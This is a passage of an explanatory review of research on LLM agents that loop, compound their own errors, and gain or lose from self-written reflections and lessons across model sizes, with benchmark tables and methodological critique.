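*TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family loop less. In WebShop, Qwen3's loop rate supports this, falling from 36.7% for the 4B model to 5.7% for the 30B model. In FrozenLake, however, the larger model looped slightly more than the smaller one in both the Qwen3 family (37.7% against 32.0%) and the Llama family. The Qwen3 size comparison is also less uneven than it looks, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token.

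Access to the history lowered the FrozenLake scores of seven of the 17 models, all seven with open weights. Most of these drops were between 0.5 and 2.2 points, which means little with 100 puzzles, but GLM-4 9B fell from 12.7 to 7.2 and Phi-4-reasoning from 70.7 to 48.8. In WebShop, every model did better with its history. *TIDE* argues that the history hurt some models in FrozenLake because the grid already shows everything the agent needs, and those models treat the redundant text as relevant.

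The figures don't support the idea that the history hurts by causing loops. The history hurt Phi-4-reasoning the most, though the model spent only 1.4% of its FrozenLake actions in loops, and barely hurt Qwen3 30B, which spent more than a third of its actions in loops. A direct test would compare loop ratios with and without the history, but *TIDE* reports them only with it.

Loops also seem a poor explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that collapsed in MiniGrid. It solved only 12% of the FrozenLake puzzles, yet about 95% of its actions fell outside loops. Unless the program missed many longer cycles, the model mostly failed in other ways, such as walking into a hole, wandering, or using the stop command that the prompt allows. There is no random player for comparison, so it is unclear whether 12% is below chance. Loops may therefore not explain every collapse, and the MiniGrid zeros could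 have another cause. Within four models that *TIDE* examined puzzle by puzzle, scores were lower where loop ratios were higher, but many puzzles with few loops also had low scores.

In a smaller test that comes closer to policy feedback, four models with 4 to 9 billion weights summarised their own trajectory and reasoning during the episode. Compared with the plain history, the summaries lowered the AUV in 19 of 20 combinations of model and environment. In FrozenLake, three of the four models did worse with their summaries than with no history: Llama 3.1 8B fell from 8.0 to 5.3, GLM-4 9B from 12.7 to 2.7, and Mistral 7B from 6.1 to zero. Qwen3 4B did slightly better with a summary than with no history (45.7 against 42.8).

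Agents also repeat themselves outside grid and shopping tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a set of tests on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, counts an agent as repetitive if it makes the same tool call with identical arguments in at least three consecutive turns. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples and another in 28.9%. These figures are shares of samples, so they aren't comparable with loop ratios. The first model often gave up right after repeating itself.

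### Copying the most frequent action

The models in *TIDE* put nearly all their probability on one action when they are in a loop. A model could become that certain because the situation keeps giving it the same evidence, or because its own repeated actions have become the most prominent pattern in the prompt. Bandit games help to separate these possibilities. In a bandit game, the player repeatedly chooses among several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and has to try them all often enough to find the best one.

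Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-4 five buttons and the raw record of its earlier choices. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In more than 60% of the runs, GPT-4 tried the best button a few times at most and then never pressed it again. Only one of the settings they tested led to good exploration. In that setting, GPT-4 received a hint to explore, reasoned step by step, and saw a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward. The same setting failed without the summary. An ordinary program computed the summary, so it was always accurate, unlike one the model writes itself.

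These results don't show whether repetition itself causes more repetition. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this directly with Google's Gemma 2 models. They generated short records of random play with ten buttons, then repeated the last action in the record up to 100 times and measured how likely the model was to choose each button next. They counted a choice as frequency bias only if the record contained a button with a higher reward. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the 27B model 14%. The larger model instead stuck to the button with the highest reward it had already seen and neglected the untried ones.

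The researchers inserted the repetitions themselves, so the results are causal evidence that each copy of an action in the record made the small model more likely to repeat it, even when the action earned a low reward. Schmied and colleagues attribute this bias to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue whatever pattern a text contains.

The 2B model was then trained with reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning and rewarded for the payouts it earned. Training weakened its habit of choosing the most frequent action in the record. With up to ten repetitions, it chose that action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. With many more repetitions, it still chose that action often.

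*DeLoop* (2026) also changes the model's weights, because loops persisted even when agents had summaries designed to preserve their past actions. It finds places where an agent eventually broke out of a loop and trains the model to prefer the action that got it out. The persistence of loops despite these summaries suggests that notes about what an agent has already tried may not stop it from trying the same thing again.

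Frequency bias doesn't by itself push scores below chance. In a bandit game, a player who picks one button at random and presses it forever has the same expected payout as one who picks at random every time, and the Gemma models easily beat random play. In a maze, repeating an action can leave the agent where it was, so a habit that does little harm in a bandit game can reduce the score to zero.

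### Errors that lead to more errors

A history can also contain mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied their effect with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a long prompt, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency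 of a model to make new mistakes after seeing a record of earlier ones.

Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so they could handle the length of the prompt. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

Reasoning helped much more. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which work through a problem before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. This could be because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. But the set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and when Sinha and colleagues read the new reasoning, they found no references to the old answers. Ignoring those answers would keep a model from being misled by them, but an agent that has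 to use its notes may not have the same protection.

Loop ratios were lower with reasoning in some cases and higher in others. Thinking mode reduced Qwen3 4B's loop ratio in FrozenLake from 32.0% to 9.8%, but increased it from 15.8% to 28.5% when the model had to stack blocks. In WebShop, Phi-4-reasoning also looped more than Phi-4 (35.7% against 2.6%).

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't require training. They first told the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models for a while, but the checks filled their prompts and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Separately, they showed the model only its most recent turns, which improved accuracy substantially. This works for a running total because the latest total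 contains everything the model needs, which is not true of the latest observation in a household search.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tracked the effect of a single error in Qwen3 8B rather than a general error rate. The model processed a long series of records and had to number each answer. After at least 100 steps, Serval changed the number on one of the model's answers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval placed an exact reminder of the last valid number before each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

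Continuing from the last number is a sensible way to count, so this is weaker evidence of a flaw than the running-total result. But it does show how little is needed for an error to persist when the model's only source is its own text. The reminder also came from a program that had the right answer, which an agent reviewing its own failures lacks. Serval found that irrelevant text before each message could also start such errors. The counter went wrong in all 20 runs with the added text and in none without it, and it rarely recovered.

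Evidence from ordinary agent tasks is less direct. Sinha and colleagues searched failed trajectories annotated by other researchers for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes. They estimate that 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resemble self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. Also, nobody altered the histories to test whether the agents would otherwise have recovered.

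### Better moves that the agent does not choose

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent in a loop has information internally that another move is better. They examined the activations of three models, which are the numbers a network computes internally before it produces its output. The task was a 5×5 grid in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells but has a map of everything it has seen so far. Qwen2.5 7B reached the goal within 24 steps in 12.6% of episodes, and 81.2% of its episodes contained a back-and-forth pattern (A, B, A, B). Qwen2.5 32B succeeded in 58.1% of episodes and showed the pattern in 41.6%. These are shares of episodes rather than of actions, so they can't be compared directly with the ratios in *TIDE*.

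The researchers then trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to read each move's value from the activations. They defined this value by the length of the shortest remaining route on the agent's current map. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the agent chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. In WebShop, where the probe compared pairs of products, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation.

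A probe can find information that the model never uses, and the probe may compute part of the result itself. The grid probe did better than straight-line distance when a known obstacle required a detour, so its predictions reflected more than the position of the goal. To test whether value information could change behaviour, Luo and colleagues learned how activations shift when one action becomes better than another, and added that shift during play. On 100 new maps, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 14 successes to 30, and the share of its episodes with a back-and-forth pattern fell from 85% to 64%. The other two models gained six and nine successes, which could be chance. Before each move, the program also replaced any attempt to leave the grid or enter a known obstacle with the valid move that the probe ranked highest. If the unsteered agents' moves were not corrected in this way, the corrections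 could account for part of the gain.

This experiment explains why an agent can stay in a loop even when it has the information needed to leave, but it doesn't show that the history caused the loop. The grid prompt contains a map rather than a list of past moves, so an agent moving back and forth between two familiar cells gets the same prompt each time it returns to a given cell. A model that always outputs its most likely action will then repeat its moves, even with no record of them to copy.

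Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap without looking inside the network. They asked Gemma 2 27B to score each button using a standard formula that gives extra credit to rarely tried buttons, then press the one with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When the calculation was right, it still pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. Similarly, a correct explanation in an agent's notes may not change what the agent does.

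### False observations that raised success

If accurate feedback can keep an agent in a loop, inaccurate feedback might break the loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has 20 steps to work out how to move the target part.

The idea came from a robot controlled by OpenAI's o1 model. The model solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials whether it received plain camera images, images with depth information or an exact description of the parts. But it reached that success rate after 11 steps with plain images and 15 with the exact description. It misread the results of about a fifth of its actions with plain images, compared with 5% with the description.

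In a simulation with GPT-4o, the researchers then reversed the reported outcome of an action with a fixed probability, while leaving the puzzle itself unchanged. With accurate reports, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of its 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, in roughly two trials in three, which was its highest rate. Success declined again when the reports became even less reliable. The share of trials in which the agent repeated a sequence of three or more actions started at about 80%, fell by about 26% when 40% of the reports were false, and then rose.

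Zenkri and Brock suggest that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so an accurate report gives the agent the same input and the agent repeats the move, while a false report changes the input. This fits the MiniGrid result in which an accurate record of the last move reduced Qwen's success rate to zero.

Loops are still only a possible explanation, though. Across the simulation, conditions with more loops had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69), but success could itself partly account for fewer loops. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so successful trials are often shorter and leave less time for repetition. The researchers also note that they tested only OpenAI models, which no longer represented the state of the art. A better test of the loop explanation would block repeated sequences while keeping every report accurate.

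### What a reset changes

A reset ends a physical cycle by returning the agent to the start, so only text carried into the next episode can restart it. A reflection of a few sentences contains much less repetition to trigger frequency bias than a hundred copies of one action. But a summary such as "turn right to face the goal" can still restart the cycle, and agents in household tasks sometimes write the same wrong reflection after several failures in a row.

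Suppose the player in the four-cell room plays five episodes. If it draws a new pair of moves before each one, its chance of reaching the goal at least once is 1 − 0.875⁵, or about 49%. If it writes down its first pair and keeps using it, the chance remains 12.5%. The first pair is as likely to work as a new one, but repeating it removes the benefit of trying again.

However, both versions of the player have the same average success rate per episode, so persistence alone doesn't explain why Llama's MiniGrid success rate fell when it kept its summary across episodes. The loop ratios for those episodes and the summaries that preceded them would show whether Llama was repeating itself.

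## How the effect changes with model size

The MiniGrid tests did not show whether the smaller model coped better with its own policy summaries because of its size. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) compared four open-weight models with 8, 12, 14 and 70 billion parameters.

### Reflection, rules and planning in four games

The games come from SmartPlay, a set of text games for testing language-model agents. The two-armed bandit has two slot machines, one of which pays better. In Rock Paper Scissors, the opponent favours some moves over others. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent must move three stacked disks to another rod, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, the agent must pick up a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. The game's descriptions use changing synonyms for these objects.

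The base agent's prompt already contains the game's manual, the full record of the current episode, the latest observation and the legal actions. Wong and colleagues added three kinds of help:

- **Reflection.** After every action, the model compares the record with the goal and writes a brief suggestion for its next prompt. The program deletes these suggestions when the episode ends.
- **Oracle.** After the first episode, the model writes a set of general rules. For each later episode it adds, removes or modifies one rule, and the agent plays with the changed set. The program keeps the change only if the episode earns a higher reward, and otherwise restores the old rules.
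- **Planner.** Before every action, the model simulates up to three steps ahead and picks the action with the highest expected reward, which the agent then takes.

Only the Oracle's rules carry over between episodes, so most of this study concerns feedback within an episode. Wong and colleagues always combined the Oracle and the planner with reflection, so measuring what the carried rules add requires comparing reflection plus Oracle with reflection alone. The Oracle's test is also weak, because one lucky episode can preserve a bad rule. In the bandit game, the better machine can change between episodes, and a rule that favours one machine will pass if that machine happens to pay well in the next episode.

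The table shows the median of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The score is the number of optimal choices in the first two games, the number of disks on the goal rod in Hanoi, and the total reward in Messenger.

| Model and method | Bandit | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, base | 40.35 (37.45 to 41.65) | 17.15 (16.00 to 17.85) | 0.20 (0.20 to 0.30) | −0.15 (−0.45 to −0.15) |
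| + reflection | 37.40 (36.40 to 38.50) | 16.40 (15.05 to 19.80) | 0.90 (0.40 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.35 to 0.10) |
| + reflection, Oracle | 37.00 (36.00 to 40.00) | 26.00 (12.00 to 36.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00 to 0.00) |
| + reflection, planner | 34.00 (30.00 to 35.00) | 17.00 (15.00 to 28.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 2.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, base | 34.20 (30.95 to 36.30) | 16.50 (16.40 to 19.05) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.10) | −0.20 (−0.20 to −0.15) |
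| + reflection | 31.50 (28.50 to 32.15) | 19.70 (18.30 to 20.50) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.60) | −0.35 (−0.40 to −0.25) |
| + reflection, Oracle | 29.00 (21.00 to 39.00) | 18.00 (15.00 to 26.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |
| + reflection, planner | 27.00 (23.00 to 28.00) | 11.00 (10.00 to 33.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 1.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, base | 41.00 (40.55 to 41.40) | 18.80 (17.50 to 19.15) | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.20) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.55) |
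| + reflection | 34.55 (33.30 to 35.00) | 20.05 (19.25 to 20.15) | 0.70 (0.50 to 1.20) | 0.25 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| + reflection, Oracle | 38.00 (37.00 to 40.00) | 20.00 (15.00 to 21.00) | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) |
| + reflection, planner | 32.05 (29.00 to 33.00) | 20.05 (19.50 to 20.25) | 0.90 (0.00 to 2.00) | 1.00 (0.40 to 1.00) |
| Llama3.3-70B, base | 41.70 (40.90 to 41.90) | 22.20 (21.55 to 25.05) | 2.00 (2.00 to 2.00) | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.10) |
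| + reflection | 41.50 (41.50 to 42.80) | 26.80 (25.95 to 27.55) | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.80) | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.40) |
| + reflection, Oracle | 44.00 (39.00 to 44.00) | 29.00 (15.00 to 30.00) | 2.00 (2.00 to 2.00) | 0.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |
| + reflection, planner | 40.00 (34.00 to 48.00) | 30.00 (27.00 to 37.00) | 1.00 (1.00 to 2.00) | −1.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |

Wong and colleagues describe each run's score as an average over its episodes, but most of the Oracle and planner scores look like results from single episodes. Of the 96 figures in those rows, 90 are whole numbers, which averages over many episodes rarely are. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because Mistral-Nemo-12B with the planner reached the Messenger goal in only 7.8% of episodes in a separate test, so its average there should be far below the table's 1.00. Single-episode scores vary much more than averages, so the wide ranges in these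 rows, which Wong and colleagues attribute to unstable prompting methods, may come partly from the scoring.

The base and reflection rows are safer to compare. In the bandit game, reflection lowered the medians of the three smaller models and barely changed that of the 70B model, as one would expect if size protected against harm. In Hanoi, by contrast, reflection raised the scores of the two smallest models and halved that of the largest. The 70B model gained from reflection in Rock Paper Scissors and Messenger. DeepSeek-R1-14B, the only reasoning model of the four, had lower medians with reflection in three of the four games, more games than any other model.

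Three runs per cell are too few to support much more detail. Even if reflection had no effect, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three runs with it all scored higher, or all scored lower, than every run without it. Chance alone would therefore produce one or two such separations among the 16 comparisons between base and reflection. There are eight, five gains and three losses, so reflection probably had real effects in both directions. DeepSeek-R1-14B's loss in the bandit game is the clearest, because its worst base run scored more than five points above its best run with reflection. Llama3-8B's base and reflection scores overlap in that game, so its smaller loss could be due to chance.

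The fall in the 70B model's Hanoi score is also hard to interpret, because the number of disks on the goal rod is a poor measure of progress. The two smaller disks can reach that rod in three moves, for a score of 2. But the largest disk can't move there until both have left, so the shortest solution from that position still takes seven moves, as many as from the start. The model averaged exactly 2.00 in every base run, so it may have ended in that position each time. Its lower score with reflection therefore doesn't show that it ended further from a solution.

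### Long prompts and interference

Wong and colleagues offer different explanations for small and large models. They argue that in a simple game, reflections and plans lengthen the prompt and make it harder for a small model to find the little information that matters. To play a bandit game well, a model only needs to count past rewards, which are already in the base prompt.

They also found a problem with the advice itself, which warned the agent to "avoid pulling the same machine too frequently without exploring the other option". In one example, Llama3-8B with reflection and the Oracle kept alternating between a machine that had always returned 1 and one that had always returned −1. That advice would be harmful in a short prompt too. Reflection also lengthened the prompt in Hanoi, where the two smallest models improved, so length alone can't explain the losses. Wong and colleagues did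 not test neutral text of the same length.

One suggested explanation for the losses in large models is that elaborate prompting can interfere with abilities they already have. In Messenger, the planner made the 70B model so cautious about the enemy that it took detours and ran out of steps. Yet reflection helped the same model in that game. Interference describes the losses, but a designer can't use it to predict which tasks the prompting will hurt.

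A further test compared Mistral-Nemo-12B with a random player. On the three-disk puzzle, the agent placed fewer disks than the random player with every method, including the base prompt. With two disks, the base agent solved 2% of episodes and the random player 32%. Reflection raised the agent's rate to 20%, and adding the Oracle raised it to 42%. If these percentages come from 50 episodes, as their even values suggest, the base agent succeeded once and the agent with the Oracle's rules 21 times, a difference far too large to be chance. Rules carried across episodes can therefore help a model that does worse than random play without them. The puzzle suits such rules because it starts from the same position every time.

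### Reflection after failure in ScienceWorld

An older study, *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), covers a wider range of models and does carry reflections across attempts. It tested three models on the 30 ScienceWorld tasks. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, but Lippmann and colleagues rank it as the largest of the three. They compared a plain ReAct agent with a Reflexion agent that had up to four rounds. Their own method, Sweet&Sour, also has the model reflect on what worked after each completed subgoal. The last column gives the number of tasks on which Reflexion scored below the plain agent.

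| Model | Plain agent | Reflexion | Sweet&Sour | Tasks lower with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 21.7 | 32.5 | 18 of 30 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24.8 | 27.6 | 44.6 | 13 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 45.3 | 54.6 | 11 of 30 |

Here the larger models gained more from reflecting on failures. Llama's average rose slightly because a few large gains outweighed losses on most tasks. On one conductivity task, Llama's score dropped from 52.4 to 9.2, while Mistral Large 2's fell from 51.7 to 25.8 and GPT-4o's stayed near 73. But GPT-4o also had large losses, including a drop from 55.6 to 24.7 on one of the tasks about powering a device.

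The effect of Reflexion depended as much on the task as on the model. It lowered the scores of all three models on nine tasks and raised them on eight. Each task has at most ten variations, so small differences mean little, and part of the average gain may come from the extra rounds. The largest model was also the best at the tasks before it reflected, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of initial skill.

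Lippmann and colleagues attribute the losses to recording only failures, which leaves the agent with no record of what it did right. When they limited their own method to failures, its averages fell to 24.6, 31.1 and 44.9, close to those of Reflexion. Reflecting on successes as well as failures therefore made a large difference at every size.

### Writing lessons and using them

In all these tests, one model both writes the feedback and reads it, so a poor result could mean that it wrote bad advice or failed to use good advice. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two roles.

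Six models each attempted a set of training tasks. Five of them also wrote lessons (Qwen3.5-9B could not reliably follow the writing procedure). Each writer wrote lessons for all six models, including itself. It read the trajectories of the model that would use the lesson one by one, noted up to three patterns in each, and merged the patterns into a single lesson of at most 3,000 characters. The user then attempted new tasks of the same kind with the lesson in its prompt. With five kinds of task, there were 150 combinations of writer, user and kind of task.

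The lesson lowered the score in 25% of the pairings. The share was 13% each for spreadsheets and software repair, but 47% for ALFWorld. The table gives each user's ALFWorld score without a lesson, then its average change in percentage points across the five writers.

| User | ALFWorld, no lesson (%) | ALFWorld | Spreadsheets | Software repair | Web search | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
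| GPT-5.4 | 68.66 | +4.93 | +9.66 | +2.85 | +4.38 | +2.27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.24 | +2.84 | +2.40 | +2.91 | −0.50 | +5.15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.56 | −0.15 | +2.90 | +1.76 | −1.04 | +2.60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.99 | −1.59 | +3.90 | +2.29 | +5.32 | +4.93 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.21 | −1.34 | +1.50 | +2.53 | +2.29 | +1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.07 | −1.69 | +1.46 | +0.37 | +3.38 | +1.12 |

On ALFWorld, both GPT models gained from all five writers, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models lost on average. No pairing lost more than 3.5 points, which is about one standard error for a model that solves half of 134 games in each of three runs. Repeating the same games probably makes the true error somewhat smaller. If the lessons had no effect, about half the pairings would still be negative, so a 47% rate is not evidence of general harm. Each user's five results also share a baseline,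 so an unusually good or bad baseline would shift them all in the same direction.

A model wrote its own lesson in 25 pairings, which are the closest to self-generated feedback. Of these, 19 gained, five lost and one did not change.

Models that benefited from lessons did not necessarily write good ones. GPT-5.4 gained more from lessons on ALFWorld than any other model, but the lessons it wrote lowered the scores of the six models that used them by 0.66 points on average, the worst result among the five writers. On spreadsheets, it scored highest without lessons but wrote the least useful lessons. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the most useful spreadsheet lessons, although it was one of the weaker models at that task.

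A model that solves a task well may still be poor at recognising which advice another agent needs. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of lessons and asked which would lead to better performance. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two lessons differed in effect by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so the lesson it judged better was usually the worse one.

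The model that uses a lesson may be unable to carry out the method it recommends. In the spreadsheet tasks, lessons led GPT-5.4 to calculate answers in Python and write the final values into the sheet, which was more reliable than its usual formulas. Lessons led Qwen3.5-9B to edit workbooks in place, which preserved their structure but required more steps, and the model made more mistakes.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian et al., 2026) reports clearer cases of this mismatch. A document-search lesson written by Qwen-3.5-4B lowered that model's own accuracy from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised that of Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%. The procedure was useful, but the small model could not follow it through long documents. The small model's spreadsheet lesson, by contrast, contained workarounds such as single-line Python commands, which helped it avoid errors but kept Gemini-3.5-Flash from writing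 complete scripts. Gemini's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 18.1%.

Studies disagree on how much the choice of writer matters. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven writers, from Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their average effects differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. In *Work2Skill* (2026), however, lessons written by GPT-5.5 worked better than those written by Qwen3.5-9B, whichever of the two models used them. The writers in that study worked from recordings of people using a computer, which may be harder to interpret than an agent's own log.

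### Size, family or skill at the task

Within a single family, larger models sometimes benefit more. Tang and colleagues report average gains of 12.3, 17.5 and 23.9 points for Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), very small models tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, and the tendency weakened with size in every family. But the largest of those models had only 1.7 billion weights, and among the larger models in *TIDE*, loops did not consistently decline with size. Huang and colleagues also found that the more capable Gemini-3.1-Pro gained less than Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, about 1.2 points compared with about 3.0, averaged over the five kinds of task.

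Skill at the task is no better as a simple predictor. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite solved almost the same share of ALFWorld games without lessons, yet with lessons one gained on average and the other lost. However, their lessons differed because each model used lessons from its own trajectories. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave several models the same memory, and two that started at 72.4 and 73.5 gained 15.6 and 4.8 points, respectively.

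The relation may also reverse among the strongest models. Lin and colleagues found the largest gains among mid-ability models. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Qwen3-32B often failed to open the lessons, and it followed them less closely as a task went on. Claude Opus 4.6 had less room to improve. Lin and colleagues report only each user's best result among three writers, which tends to hide losses.

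Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, recorded losses among strong models. They gave five Claude models short notes on related bugs that had already been solved, then tested them on 99 repair tasks. The three weaker models gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points, while the solve rate fell from 52.5% to 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 47.5% to 39.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues argue that the notes displaced the reasoning of models that would have found the bug unaided. Each model was run only once, and the larger drop is only about 1.1 standard errors, but both models also did worse under the three other ways of supplying notes that were tested. The notes came from a fixed pool, so the results are evidence about using lessons, not writing them.

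On ALFWorld, gains and losses matched model family more closely than size or skill. Both GPT models gained, while the Gemini and Qwen models lost on average. On web search, however, GPT-5.4-mini lost slightly, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and both Qwen models gained. The ALFWorld pattern may not hold for other models, because the comparison includes only two per family.

How the lessons were made and checked can matter more than any of these three properties. In Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B started at 36% on ALFWorld, and lessons written in a single pass lowered its score by 1.7 points on average. In Tang and colleagues' study, the same model started at 35% and reached 63% with lessons it had developed itself. Their program revised the lessons over several rounds and kept a revision only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks. The two procedures differ in other ways,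 so this check may not explain the whole gap. Still, none of the three properties predicts harm well enough to replace testing the particular model with and without its lessons on tasks it has not seen.

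## False self-diagnoses in household tasks

A reflection that gives the wrong reason for a failed attempt can do harm. In the earlier mug-and-lamp example, the wrong diagnosis was harmless because the reflection also recorded where the lamp was. Dixit and colleagues looked for tasks in which a wrong diagnosis persisted. They started from public logs of a Reflexion agent's attempts at the 134 ALFWorld test games, with up to 15 trials per game.

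### Memory confabulation and the reflection repetition rate

Dixit and colleagues use the term "memory confabulation" for a false diagnosis that an agent stores and keeps acting on in later trials, even though every reset presents the correct task again. In psychology, confabulation means mistaking something the mind has made up for something observed. The researchers distinguish memory confabulation from hallucination, which is typically a single false output. A confabulated memory lasts longer because it becomes part of the input to later attempts.

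To find confabulated reflections automatically, Dixit and colleagues flag any that don't mention the object the task asks for. If the task is to cool a mug, they flag every reflection without the word "mug". This rule is crude because it would flag "I should open the drawers before moving on", which could be a correct diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge the opposite problem, that a reflection can name the right object and still be wrong about the failure.

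Their second measure, the reflection repetition rate (RRR), shows how often an agent rewrites the same reflection:

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections are near copies if their similarity is at least 0.85 according to SequenceMatcher, a Python tool. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Suppose an agent writes these five reflections on one task:

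1. I should heat the tomato before I go to the table.
2. I should heat the tomato before I go to the shelf.
3. The mug was on the counter, so I will start there.
4. I should heat the potato before I go to the table.
5. I never cooled the mug, so I will open the fridge.

The second and fourth reflections are near copies of the first, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.96. The third and fifth are new, so two of the four later reflections are near copies, a rate of 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a task's reflections frozen when the rate is 0.5 or higher, so this list just qualifies. The rate measures wording, not meaning, so the fourth reflection counts as a copy even though it names a different object, while a reflection that repeated the same mistake in new words would not count.

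### Sixteen tasks with frozen reflections

The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks, and its reflections were frozen on 16 of those 50. It needed an average of 7.6 trials on those 16 tasks and 1.5 on the others. Across the 50 tasks, the repetition rate and the number of trials had a rank correlation of 0.81.

Part of this correlation comes from the formula. A single reflection has nothing to repeat, and because the other 34 tasks averaged 1.5 trials, about half or more of them must have had only one trial. Longer runs also offer more chances of a match, because each new reflection is compared with all the earlier ones.

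None of the agent's 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

### Does a bare pass or fail cause false diagnoses?

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false diagnoses to the feedback, which is a single pass or fail for the whole episode. An agent that fails after 30 actions isn't told which of them was the mistake. The reflecting model still has to write an explanation, so it invents a plausible one. They call this the feedback granularity hypothesis.

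A lack of information about individual steps doesn't fully explain false diagnoses in ALFWorld. The reflecting model reads the whole trajectory, in which "Nothing happens" follows each failed action, so it can see which actions failed. It isn't told why they failed, and it has to judge which failures mattered. That could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why a model would write about a tomato when the task description in the same record asks for a mug.

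For comparison, they looked at Reflexion logs for HumanEval, a collection of Python problems. Here the agent runs unit tests, which call a function with a particular input and compare the result with the expected one, so a failed test identifies a specific error. Reflections were frozen on 4 of the 23 problems (17%), compared with 32% of the ALFWorld tasks. With so few problems, this gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Frozen reflections were much more common on WebShop, at 55 of 67 tasks, but shopping differs from programming in many ways besides the feedback.

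Dixit and colleagues also report a frozen rate of 46% for HotPotQA, but this is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials. It measures failure rather than repeated reflections, so it doesn't belong in the comparison.

Specific feedback doesn't guarantee a specific diagnosis either. On one HumanEval problem, which asks for a function that finds where a polynomial equals zero, the agent gave the same explanation in all nine reflections and never identified the input that caused the failure.

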